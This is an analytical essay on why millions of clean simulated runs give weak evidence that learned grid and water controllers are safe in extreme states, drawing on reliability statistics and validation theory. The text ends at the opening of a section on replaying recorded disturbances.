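# Simulation evidence for grid and water controllers in extreme conditions

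## Controllers, simulators and the extreme states of a network

An electric power grid carries electricity from generators to customers over lines, transformers and switches. A public water network carries water from treatment works to taps through mains, pumps, valves and tanks. Both need constant adjustment. Controllers are the devices and software that make the adjustments, and operators are the people who supervise them from a control room. Engineers test new controllers mostly in simulators, which are programs that calculate how a network would respond, because they are not allowed to cause a real blackout for a test. They check the simulators against measurements, most of which come from ordinary days.

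Critics of testing controllers in simulation argue that the evidence it yields is weakest for extreme states, the rare and highly stressed conditions of severe storm damage, restoration after collapse, or a cascade (a sequence of outages in which earlier losses cause later ones). The argument applies most strongly to learned controllers, software whose rule for acting comes from machine learning, usually by trial and error in a simulator. Such a controller may have had no exposure to a real emergency before it has to handle one.

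### Who acts, and how fast

Wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment, and any mismatch makes the frequency drift from 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. The fastest controllers belong to the protection system. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by staff of the US energy regulator, explains that relays detect excessive current from a short circuit and trip circuit breakers, which cut out the faulty section. Relays often reconnect the line after a preset delay, and disconnect it for good if the fault is still there. All this happens without a human decision, usually within a fraction of a second.

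*Grid Reliability During Abnormal Operations* (2025), from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), explains that when a large generator trips, inertia slows the fall in frequency before any controller does. Inertia is the resistance of heavy spinning machines to a change of speed. A grid with nominal frequency f₀ that loses a fraction ΔP of its generation starts to slow at f₀ΔP/2H hertz per second, where H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the machines could supply their full output. With f₀ = 60, ΔP = 0.05 and H = 4, the rate is 0.375 hertz per second. If nothing else responded, frequency would pass 59.5 hertz in 1.3 seconds, too soon for an operator to do anything useful. Around 59.5 hertz, many North American utilities begin automatic load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid.

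Slower loops take over from there. Governors on the turbines raise output within seconds, and automatic generation control adjusts it over the following minutes. Operators schedule the plants, typically by the hour. They also shift output between plants to prepare for the next possible contingency (ESIG, *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations*, 2025). A contingency is the loss of one or more network components, such as a line, generator or pump, that a study assumes and tests. Operators have few options in an emergency. *Risk Assessment of Cascading Outages* (Vaiman, Bell and colleagues, 2011), by an engineers' task force, lists limiting key power transfers, arming automatic defence schemes, splitting the grid into islands and, under extreme circumstances, adjusting or temporarily disabling certain relays.

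Water networks mostly change more slowly than power grids, because tanks hold hours of supply. Pressure-reducing valves adjust themselves, and simple automatic rules start a pump when a tank falls below a set level. Operators plan pumping over the day and decide which valves to close around a burst main. Storm drainage has to respond as fast as the rain arrives, and its gates and pumps may have an hour or less to make room. The one fast exception is a pump that stops suddenly, which sends a pressure wave down the pipe within seconds, sometimes strong enough to break it. Pumps also stop when the grid fails, so the two kinds of network sometimes face extreme conditions at the same time.

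### The operating states

In 1967 the engineer Tomas Dy Liacco proposed that grid control should have different aims in preventive, emergency and restorative conditions. Fink and Carlsen (1978), in *Operating under stress and strain*, set out control objectives for several levels of emergency, and engineers still teach the resulting five-state scheme. The scheme uses two requirements, that generation meets all demand and that every component stays within its limits on current, voltage and frequency. It also considers security, which is whether both requirements would still be met after the next contingency.

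| State | Demand met | Limits respected | Secure against the next loss | Aim of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Run cheaply, keep the margin |
| Alert | Yes | Yes | No | Rebuild the margin |
| Emergency | Yes | No | No | Relieve overloads before equipment trips |
| In extremis | No | No | No | Save what still runs |
| Restorative | No | Yes | Usually not | Reconnect plants and customers |

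The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets out a similar scheme in European law. A grid enters the alert state when, for example, one listed contingency would violate a limit even after the operator's countermeasures. It enters the emergency state when it violates a limit, or when the control room's monitoring or communication tools are out for more than 30 minutes. Instead of "in extremis", the regulation has a blackout state, which means that more than half of demand is lost or that there is no voltage anywhere in the area for at least three minutes. The Belgian grid operator uses these categories in practice, publishing a notice whenever its system enters the emergency, blackout or restoration state, as Elia's *System State Notifications* page explains.

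A wrong action becomes much more harmful further down the table. A grid in the normal state can, by definition, withstand the loss of any one listed component. A controller that opens the wrong line therefore does about as much harm as lightning striking that line, and an operator can close the line again. This holds only for single mistakes, since software that opened five lines at once could do more harm in any state. In the alert state, opening one wrong line can push the grid over a limit. In an emergency, it adds to a sequence of losses already under way, and Vaiman and colleagues note that there is "often little to no time for operators to correct an erroneous control ...". In a webinar on intelligent emergency control, Huang (2023) said that automatic control after a disturbance must find a solution in under 5 seconds on a grid of more than 20,000 buses, the nodes where lines, generators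 and loads meet.

Operators have more time during restoration, but hardly more room for error. They follow what IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2021) calls the black-start restoration plan, reconnecting facilities step by step and gradually bringing frequency and voltage back within limits. A black start means restarting a power plant and rebuilding a grid without outside supply. A newly restarted part of the grid has few machines and little inertia, so connecting too large a block of customers too soon can bring it down again. According to the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), different organisations also assess damage, supply crews, rank repairs and carry them out simultaneously, many under their own restoration plans.

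### Contingency analysis

Grid engineers assume that equipment will fail without warning and prepare the grid for this in advance. The N-1 criterion, in FERC's wording, requires the system to remain secure after the unexpected loss of its most important generator or transmission facility. An N-1 contingency is the failure of one component, and an N-2 contingency is the failure of two. An N-1 secure grid survives any single loss.

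To run the check, software models the present grid from live measurements, removes one component, calculates where the power would flow instead and compares the result with the limits. It then puts the component back and repeats the process with the next one. Every transmission operator in the European Union must do this at least every 15 minutes. The European Commission's regulation sorts contingencies into ordinary, exceptional and out-of-range. Ordinary ones go on the list. Exceptional ones join it when, for instance, weather makes them significantly more likely, and out-of-range ones need not be on it. The regulation also suspends the N-1 requirement during switching sequences and while operators are preparing and carrying out countermeasures.

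N-1 has worked well, but it does not guarantee that a grid will avoid major disturbances. Of 26 major disturbances in a review that Vaiman and colleagues cite, 19 began with the loss of a single transmission element, though other problems made many of them worse. Testing all larger combinations soon becomes impossible, because the number of ways to lose x components out of N, ignoring order, is N!/(x!(N − x)!). A grid of 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single losses, about 50 million pairs and some 167 billion triples. If the order of the losses matters, as it can in a cascade, there are six times as many triples. Large blackouts sometimes involve tens or hundreds of outages.

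### What a simulator calculates

Most contingency screening uses a power-flow calculation, which finds the settled state of the grid for a given pattern of generation and demand. In the full alternating-current (AC) version, the real power entering the grid at bus i must equal

Pᵢ = Σⱼ VᵢVⱼ(Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ),

where V is voltage magnitude, θᵢⱼ the difference in voltage angle between buses i and j, and G and B describe the lines between them. A companion equation covers reactive power, the part of the flow that does no work for customers but holds up voltage. The faster "direct-current" (DC) approximation takes all voltages as nominal, ignores losses and reduces the flow on a line to the angle difference divided by the line's reactance. It leaves voltage magnitudes and reactive power out entirely. That is a serious gap under stress, since a shortage of reactive power is exactly what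 brings on a voltage collapse.

A quasi-steady-state simulator runs a series of such calculations. To follow a cascade, it removes a line, solves for the new settled state, trips whatever is now overloaded and solves again, until nothing more trips. It omits the fast swings between settled states. A dynamic simulator follows voltages, frequency and machine motion through time by solving differential equations for every generator and its controls in steps of a few milliseconds. It can show a generator falling out of step with the others, which no power-flow calculation can.

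Simulating 60 seconds of fast transients can take hours or days, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's account of its own project to reduce that time with machine learning. European rules reflect the difference in simulation time, requiring contingency analysis every 15 minutes but a dynamic stability assessment at least once a year, and more often where stability limits are close to binding. Cascading failures are difficult for both kinds of simulator because lines heat and sag over minutes while relays and machines react in fractions of a second. *A Review on Simulation Models of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2023) attributes the exceptional difficulty of simulating them to this mixture of time scales. ESIG's material on abnormal operations adds that the contingencies used in planning often exclude how equipment behaves when it returns to service.

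Water engineers use the same two families of simulator, one stepping from one steady flow to the next and the other tracing pressure waves. In both fields, a digital twin is a simulator of a particular real system that is updated with live measurements. Sellers and journalists use the term more loosely. For example, the University of Waterloo's *Alum startup raises $39M to modernize aging power grids* describes a digital twin as a detailed simulation that "stress-tests the system against extreme scenarios". Live measurements keep a twin close to the network's present state, but they do not by themselves show that it will be right about a state the network has never been in.

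### Verification and validation

A simulator can fail by solving its equations wrongly or by solving the wrong equations. Verification checks for the first failure. Only validation, which compares the simulator's output with the real system, can detect the second. The simulator's validated region is the range of operating conditions in which someone has made that comparison, and its model discrepancy is the gap between its output and reality that more runs cannot remove.

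Tests of GENCO, a recent neural-network solver, show how easily verification can be confused with validation. IBM Research and its partners tested it on contingencies with up to 20 failed components. Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* (2026) reports that GENCO's median residuals in these tests, the amounts by which an answer violates the balance of power at the buses, were about three times lower than those of DC solvers. This is verification, because a small residual shows that the answer obeys the power-flow equations but not whether a real grid that had just lost 20 components would settle at all. The partners also validated GENCO with a full year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus network. Such validation is valuable and fairly rare, but most hours of any year are ordinary. A Hydro-Québec researcher on the project called the exercise "a necessary first step" for steady-state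 capabilities, and the partners recommend using a classical AC solver for the critical cases.

The emphasis on ordinary conditions predates machine learning. The National Academies found in 2017 that most of the industry's planning and design work had gone into reliability and into optimal operation "during normal conditions".

### How a controller learns in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the program reads the simulated state of the network, chooses an action, such as shedding load at one substation, and receives a score that is higher if voltage recovers and lower for each customer disconnected. The simulator then computes the next state, and the cycle repeats. Over many thousands of simulated episodes, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal weights to raise the expected total score. When the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2019) announced an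 early emergency controller trained this way, it pointed to AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go with the same technique. AlphaGo improved by playing millions of moves against itself (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*). The comparison is fair for the algorithm but misleading about the evidence from simulation. Go is fully defined by its rules, so a simulated game is a real game, whereas a simulated grid only approximates a real one. A controller trained on a simulated grid will exploit the simulator's errors as readily as the features it models correctly, because the score does not distinguish between them.

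### Millions of runs

Simulated testing on a very large scale is already routine. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in parts of 15 US states and Manitoba, evaluates about 10,000 contingencies every few minutes, well over a billion calculations a year by Brookhaven Lab's figures. Most of these calculations rerun similar lists of component losses as conditions change. A grid with 10,000 components has 167 billion possible combinations of three losses. At a billion calculations a year, testing them all against a single moment's pattern of demand would take 167 years.

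Learned models have increased the number of scenarios that can be run. In March 2026 ThinkLabs AI (2026), a company that sells grid simulation to utilities, announced that its platform was "running 10 million scenarios in 10 minutes" with "greater than 99.7% accuracy on grid power flow". Its chief executive, Josh Wong, told VentureBeat that the accuracy figure is an average over large planning studies, which cover every hour of the year for three to ten years ahead. Such an average can stay at 99.7 per cent even if the model is badly wrong in the few extreme hours. The company trains its models on the output of conventional simulators and tests them against the same simulators, which by the definitions above is closer to verification than to validation. Wong also said, however, that the company brings in metering data and that a physics-based engine makes the final check in the most stringent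 uses.

ThinkLabs' product is a simulator, and the company did not claim to have proved a controller safe. No developer of a learned controller for grids or water appears to have published an explicit claim of safety across millions of contingencies. *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes nearest, and reports testing a controller for emergency load shedding on "an unprecedented 56000 scenarios". The claim that a learned controller was proven safe across millions of simulated contingencies is therefore best treated as a general type of claim, which present computing speeds make easy to produce. Even a million different pairs of failures would cover only 2 per cent of the N-2 set of a 10,000-component grid.

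### The argument in five premises

The case against resting a safety claim on such runs has five premises.

1. Control matters most in extreme states, where a wrong action costs most and leaves least time for correction.
2. Simulators have had the least checking against measurements in those same states.
3. Couplings absent from the model become active there. A coupling is a path by which a change in one component, control loop or sector alters another, as when a power cut stops the pumps that supply a hospital.
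4. Operators depart from the procedures that the simulator assumes they follow.
5. More runs do not repair the model. They shrink the random error in its answers and leave the model discrepancy where it was.

The following sections test each of the five premises, some of which matter more to the argument than others. The argument would still hold if operators turned out to follow their procedures exactly, but it would fail if there were good evidence that simulators track real cascades and restorations closely, because a small model discrepancy does little harm even when it persists through a million runs.

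## What a million simulated runs can and cannot show

Suppose a developer runs a learned controller through a million simulated contingencies and it never causes a failure. That result puts a firm upper limit on how often the controller fails inside the simulator. To limit how often it would fail on a real grid, the developer also needs to know how often the simulator would be wrong about it, which more runs of the same simulator don't measure. Fairly simple probability shows how quickly the simulator's errors come to outweigh everything else.

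### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the controller fails in a randomly chosen run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make so clean a record very unlikely, and statisticians take as their upper limit the value of p at which its chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n runs produce no failures, 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of failure per run. A million clean runs therefore give a bound of 3 in a million. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication and may be tempted to think the risk is zero. The paper gives the rule for n above 30; for smaller n, the exact bound is slightly lower.

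A Bayesian calculation, which updates an observer's prior beliefs with evidence, gives a similar result. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it survives a further time t is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another thousand. By the same reasoning, a million clean runs give only an even chance that the next million will also be clean, so calling the program "proven" would overstate the evidence.

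Littlewood and Strigini write that any such inference requires test cases that are statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in use. They knew of no method for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another. A simulated grid is a different environment from the real one, and the developer chooses how often each contingency occurs in it. The figure of 3/n therefore applies to failures recorded in the simulator, with contingencies occurring at the frequencies the developer chose.

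### From the simulator to the grid

To see what the real failure rate could be, divide operating time into short intervals and let w be the share of them that the grid spends in extreme states. A real failure in any interval falls into one of two classes. Either the simulator, given the same conditions, would have shown the failure too, or it would have wrongly shown the controller coping. The chance of a real failure cannot exceed the sum of the chances of these two cases. With b as an upper bound on simulated failure and d as an upper bound on false reassurance,

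P ≤ (1 − w)(b_N + d_N) + w(b_X + d_X),

where N marks ordinary operation and X marks extreme states. Each bracket bounds a probability, so any value above 1 counts as 1.

The rule of three gives b, provided that the runs resemble real conditions within each class of state. The quantity d measures model discrepancy in a narrow sense, as the share of intervals in which the simulator would miss a failure. Evidence about d comes only from comparing the simulator's results with what the grid did. If the simulator was right in all m independent comparisons, the rule of three gives a d of about 3/m. Without any comparisons, d could be anything up to 1. Strictly, the comparisons should include the controller's own actions, because a new controller may steer the grid into conditions that human operators would have avoided.

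Treating every wrong verdict as a possible failure is pessimistic, but there is respectable precedent for it. Designers of fault-tolerant computers often assume that components can fail only in certain ways. Littlewood and Strigini describe how an assessor can estimate the probability that this assumption holds and, to be conservative, count the system as failed whenever the assumption is false.

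### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose each interval lasts five minutes, so a year contains 105,120 of them, and w is 0.001. The grid then spends about nine hours a year in extreme states. A million clean runs in the same proportions contain about 999,000 ordinary cases and 1,000 extreme ones, so b_N is 0.000003 and b_X is 0.003. Suppose also that engineers have compared the simulator with three years of ordinary operation, or 315,360 intervals, and found no wrong verdict, so d_N is about 0.00001. They have never checked it against an extreme event, so d_X is 1.

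| Evidence | Ordinary term | Extreme term | Bound on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million runs, no extreme event checked | 0.0000125 | 0.001 | 0.00101 |
| A billion runs, no extreme event checked | 0.0000095 | 0.001 | 0.00101 |
| A million runs, 20 extreme events predicted | 0.0000125 | 0.00014 | 0.00015 |
| A million runs, 300 extreme events predicted | 0.0000125 | 0.000013 | 0.000025 |

In the first case, the extreme term makes up nearly 99 per cent of the bound, although extreme states occur only a thousandth of the time. Running a thousand times as many simulations barely changes the total. With twenty extreme events that the simulator correctly predicted in advance, d_X falls to 0.14 and the total falls by a factor of more than six. It would take about 300 such events to bring the extreme term down to the level of the ordinary one, and no utility has had that many blackouts.

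A bound of 0.001 means that the evidence is compatible with the controller failing in every storm, not that it will. A power engineer may well reply that nobody believes the simulator is wrong every time, since the laws of circuits also hold in a hurricane, and that setting d_X to 1 ignores a century of knowledge. Some statisticians would agree. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95 per cent bounds out of caution can backfire in further calculations, and concludes: "It is better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5 per cent.

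The bound can be replaced with a realistic estimate. An engineer who trusts the simulator's result in 90 per cent of extreme intervals still gets an extreme term of about 0.0001, eight times the ordinary one. At 99 per cent trust, the two terms are about equal. The conclusion therefore holds under much milder assumptions than d_X = 1, and the remaining question is whether anyone has good grounds for 99 per cent trust in a state where measurements are scarce. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that this kind of doubt needs formal treatment, and expect that treatment to keep relying heavily on expert judgement. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that a failure rate is below one in a million, but cannot rule out a rate of 1 otherwise, the worst-case rate overall is just over 1 per cent.

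### Which comparisons count

The twenty events in the example have to be separate. An eight-hour storm contains 96 five-minute intervals, but they aren't independent comparisons, because they share the same fallen lines, relay settings and shift of operators. If the simulator has the relay settings right in the first interval, it will probably have them right in the last, and if it has them wrong, its predictions may be wrong throughout the storm. One storm is therefore closer to one comparison. A single correct prediction gives a d_X of 0.95, whereas treating the intervals as 96 independent comparisons would give about 0.03.

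The same reservation applies to ordinary operation, because ordinary days resemble one another, and this weakens the example somewhat. If only whole days count as independent, three years supply 1,095 comparisons and d_N rises to about 0.0027, more than the entire extreme term. The extreme term would then no longer dominate the probability of failure, but it would still dominate the expected damage once a failure in an extreme state did about three times as much damage as one in ordinary operation. The real ratio is surely far higher, since a grid in the normal state can withstand most single mistakes.

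Events that engineers used to tune the simulator do not count either. Tuning, or calibration, means adjusting uncertain inputs until the output matches the record, so a match afterwards shows mainly that the adjustment worked. Modellers often try to avoid this problem by tuning on one half of the data and testing on the other. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, found that this precaution tends to fail in groundwater modelling. The model typically matches the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust it again, and the test becomes more calibration. They also cite a review of five audits in which researchers later compared groundwater forecasts with what had happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately, and modellers had calibrated several of them on short records that did not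 cover the range of conditions possible in the system. A grid simulator tuned on ordinary days has a similar weakness.

The example requires predictions made in advance because an engineer who reconstructs a blackout afterwards knows how it ended, and can keep correcting the inputs until the simulation ends the same way.

### Choosing the contingencies

The developer also has to decide which contingencies to run. In a grid with 10,000 components, a million runs cover only 2 per cent of the 50 million possible pairs of component failures (N-2 contingencies) and 0.0006 per cent of the triples. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible sets of 20 components, the size of a serious cascade, which is too many for coverage to be a meaningful measure.

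Random sampling can limit the share of dangerous pairs without testing most of them, so low coverage is a weaker objection than it looks. If the developer draws a million pairs at random and the controller copes with them all, the rule of three limits the dangerous pairs to 3 in a million. That still allows about 150 dangerous pairs among the 50 million, or about 500,000 dangerous triples in a similar test of triples. The risk depends heavily on which ones they are, because some components are more likely to fail together. A program that samples uniformly is no more likely to pick two circuits on the same towers than any other pair, but a windstorm can bring both down in the same minute.

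Real outages cluster in this way, and a sampling plan that treats them as independent can badly underestimate the chance of a large cascade, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose that a first outage leads on average to one more. If the further outages occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 20 or more outages in total is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Now suppose instead that each outage has an even chance of causing exactly one further outage. The average is the same, but the chance of reaching 20 is 0.5¹⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is some 600 billion times as high. Records of real blackouts are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are much more common than they would be if outages were independent.

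An error in the sampling plan directly affects b. If the plan includes a class of events k times less often than it occurs in reality, the true rate of failures from that class may be up to k times the rule-of-three bound. With a million runs and k equal to a million, the bound for that class becomes 3. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the runs put no useful limit on the rate of those failures, even if the simulator is perfect.

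Butler and Finelli describe the same problem in software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They imagine several versions of a program that vote on each output, each version failing once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures were a thousand times higher, a hundred-year test would most likely still show none, and the testers would conclude that the versions were independent.

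### Faster tests and rarer events

Butler and Finelli showed how long it takes to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. Flight-control computers may need a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A single copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies tested together would need 114 years. Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini point out that frequent faults show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

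Simulation avoids part of this difficulty. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as RKt/P, where R is the time one test takes, K the number of inputs per unit of time in real use, t the length of the mission and P the failure probability to demonstrate. They accept that testing can be feasible for a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. A grid controller that decides once every five minutes fits that description. If each simulated decision takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours would take about 380 years by their formula, or less than five months on a thousand processors. Their warning about feasibility therefore applies less to a slow grid controller than to an autopilot. It applies more to emergency control, where decisions come every few seconds or faster and each simulated run takes a lot of computation.

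They also note that a test needs a way to determine whether each answer was right. In a simulated grid, the simulator does this, so its errors directly affect the test results.

Defenders of simulation have a further answer, which is that nobody needs to wait for rare events at all. In importance sampling, the developer draws extreme conditions far more often than they occur and corrects for it afterwards. If conditions x occur with probability q(x) in reality and s(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate is

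(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) q(xᵢ)/s(xᵢ),

where I is 1 if the controller failed in run i and 0 otherwise. Someone who tests storms a thousand times too often gives each failure found in a storm a thousandth of the weight. The saving can be very large. Catching ten failures of a kind that happens once in a billion runs takes about ten billion ordinary runs, but only a thousand if the developer can sample conditions in which it happens once in a hundred. Search methods go further and hunt for the worst case, using each run to choose the next.

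These methods are worth using, and they solve the problem of b. In the worked example, devoting a million runs to extreme states would cut b_X from 0.003 to 0.000003. But with no extreme event checked, the extreme term stays at 0.001, because d_X alone already puts the bracket at its maximum. With twenty events checked, the million runs lower the bracket from 0.142 to 0.139. The methods also require q(x), the real probability of each extreme condition, including the tendency of outages to cluster, and q(x) is among the least certain numbers in the exercise.

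Search is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the controller fails in a simulated contingency, engineers have a specific case to examine, even if the simulator is flawed. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because looking for the worst case tends to lead outside the conditions for which the simulator was validated, where a finding of no failures has the least support.

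Developers can also vary the simulator itself, running each contingency with different line ratings, load responses and relay delays. This reduces the discrepancy d to the extent that it comes from uncertain values of quantities the simulator includes. It cannot reveal the effect of something the simulator leaves out, such as water pumps that stop when the power fails.

Safety engineers have drawn different conclusions from these limits. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that a program's reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case and that doing so helps to reduce risk, though it will probably not be practical in every case. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most demanding safety level, while recognising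 how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Under British nuclear industry guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, and the plant needed separate, redundant safety mechanisms to make up the difference.

### Discrepancy outside the data

If nobody can measure the discrepancy in extreme states directly, it may be possible to learn it from ordinary data and carry it over. The standard framework for this comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. They split each field observation into parts:

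observation = η × simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here x stands for the known conditions, θ for uncertain parameters that the modeller has to fit, η for a scaling factor and ε for measurement noise. The new element was δ(x), a separate term for the simulator error that remains even at the best-fitting parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan fit δ(x) to the data as a flexible curve, using a Gaussian process, and add it to the simulator's output as a correction.

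The lecture slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2014) illustrate the effect of leaving out δ with a simple machine. In theory, the work it produces is 0.65 times the effort put in, but friction pulls the actual output below that line as the effort rises. An analyst who fits a straight line to the measurements gets a slope that is too low, and more measurements make the analyst surer of the wrong slope. The slides extend this conclusion to all models, adding that it is just harder to see what is going wrong in complex ones. A million extra observations of ordinary grid operation could likewise make an analyst surer of wrong estimates for a wrongly modelled load.

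Including δ works well within the range of the data, but outside it few measurements constrain the correction. Far from any measurement, a Gaussian process centred on zero returns to a correction of zero, leaving the analyst with the raw simulator's output and a wide band of uncertainty. Another set of slides, *UQ + inverting imperfect models* (2016), calls discrepancy "easily addressed" for interpolation and "hugely important" for extrapolation. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) treats every prediction as an extrapolation of some kind, so validation has to establish whether the particular extrapolation is justified. It considers purely statistical corrections suspect for this purpose and favours corrections built on physical knowledge, which analysts then calibrate and test separately.

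Nuclear engineers also rely on simulators for accidents that they cannot stage at full scale. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021), which covers codes for the flow of heat and coolant in reactors, calls extrapolation beyond the calibrated range questionable, because the bias found in one set of experiments may not apply in another. Yet the survey also describes results in which the statistical correction substantially improved predictions for new experimental conditions.

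The most encouraging recent case comes from chip manufacturing. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) separate the model error that would remain even with perfectly known parameters from the error caused by wrong parameters. They applied the method to the multilayer mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, and it accurately predicted the mirrors' behaviour at temperatures far above those in the training data. They say that existing methods largely fail to address extrapolation.

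This success may not carry over well to a cascade. The analyst must fix the average discrepancy over parts of the range beforehand, with zero as the default, and the method treats the discrepancy as a smooth function of the conditions. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a warming mirror, but a grid under stress changes in jumps. A relay either trips or does not, and a small error in one line's current can determine whether the next ten lines stay in service. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that because a small change in software's input can abruptly change its output, good behaviour under moderate stress is weak evidence of good behaviour under slightly more.

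### Validation or confirmation

Oreskes and colleagues argue that no amount of comparison with measurements can validate a simulator of the real world. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is a logical error, affirming the consequent, since a wrong model can also give the right answer. Two of its errors may cancel out, and several different models may fit the same data equally well. Strict verification is possible only for closed systems such as mathematical proofs, and natural systems are open, meaning that their inputs are never fully known and outside influences can always affect them. A match between model and measurement can therefore confirm a model to some degree but never establish that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues suggest describing the fit in graded terms such as good, fair or poor, because "validated" sounds like a yes or a no.

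Not all modellers accept this. Rykiel (1996) reviewed the dispute among ecologists and found that some called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others said that models can only be invalidated. Part of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. Engineers use the word for a comparison with measurements over a stated range, which does not imply that the model is true, and which Oreskes and colleagues would presumably call confirmation. Taken strictly, their logical argument also counts against every empirical claim, including those used to design bridges, so it is not by itself a reason to distrust grid simulators in particular.

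Oreskes and colleagues make a stronger point about open systems. A power grid is less open than an aquifer, since engineers built it and know the impedance of most of its lines. In ordinary operation it behaves almost like a closed system, but in a storm, trees, emergency repairs, tired operators and customers' air conditioners all start to affect the outcome, and few of them appear in the equations. Oreskes and colleagues also argue that confirmation grows with the diversity of observations as well as their number. Observations from twenty different emergencies therefore provide more confirmation than observations from another 20,000 quiet afternoons, as the decomposition also implies.

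Verification is in a much better state than validation. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, judge that analysts can check with a high degree of confidence whether a program solves its equations correctly. They see validating the mathematical models as the major bottleneck.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, generalise the problem to any argument for a very small risk. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe X, the result holds only if the argument A behind it is sound. The probability that people actually care about is

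P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader gives the argument one chance in a thousand of containing a flaw, and the catastrophe one chance in a thousand of happening if it does. The overall risk comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. For a controller with a million clean runs behind it, a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument and a 1 per cent failure rate in that event would add 0.0001, over thirty times the bound from the runs themselves.

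Flaws of this kind are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones do. They sort the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. Grid software that has run flawlessly through ordinary contingencies could contain a similar bug, so verification, too, needs tests under extreme conditions.

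A flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, and Ord and colleagues accept this for risks in general. But when the claimed probability is already tiny, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. Although every argument might be wrong, they do not consider the situation hopeless. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that all the arguments fail together. For example, an analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes used three arguments in sequence, each of which would matter only if the earlier ones had failed.

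A developer could follow that example by testing the controller in a second simulator, written by another team. This is good practice, but the two simulators will probably be less independent than they look. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so teams working separately still tend to fail in the same places. For grid simulators, the hard inputs are the extreme states. If two teams take their load models from the same textbooks and their relay settings from the same utility database, their simulators will agree about a cascade but may both be wrong, with errors that measurements from a real disturbance would not share.

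## Replaying recorded grid disturbances in the simulator

In replay studies, engineers simulate a past disturbance and compare the result with what the instruments recorded.

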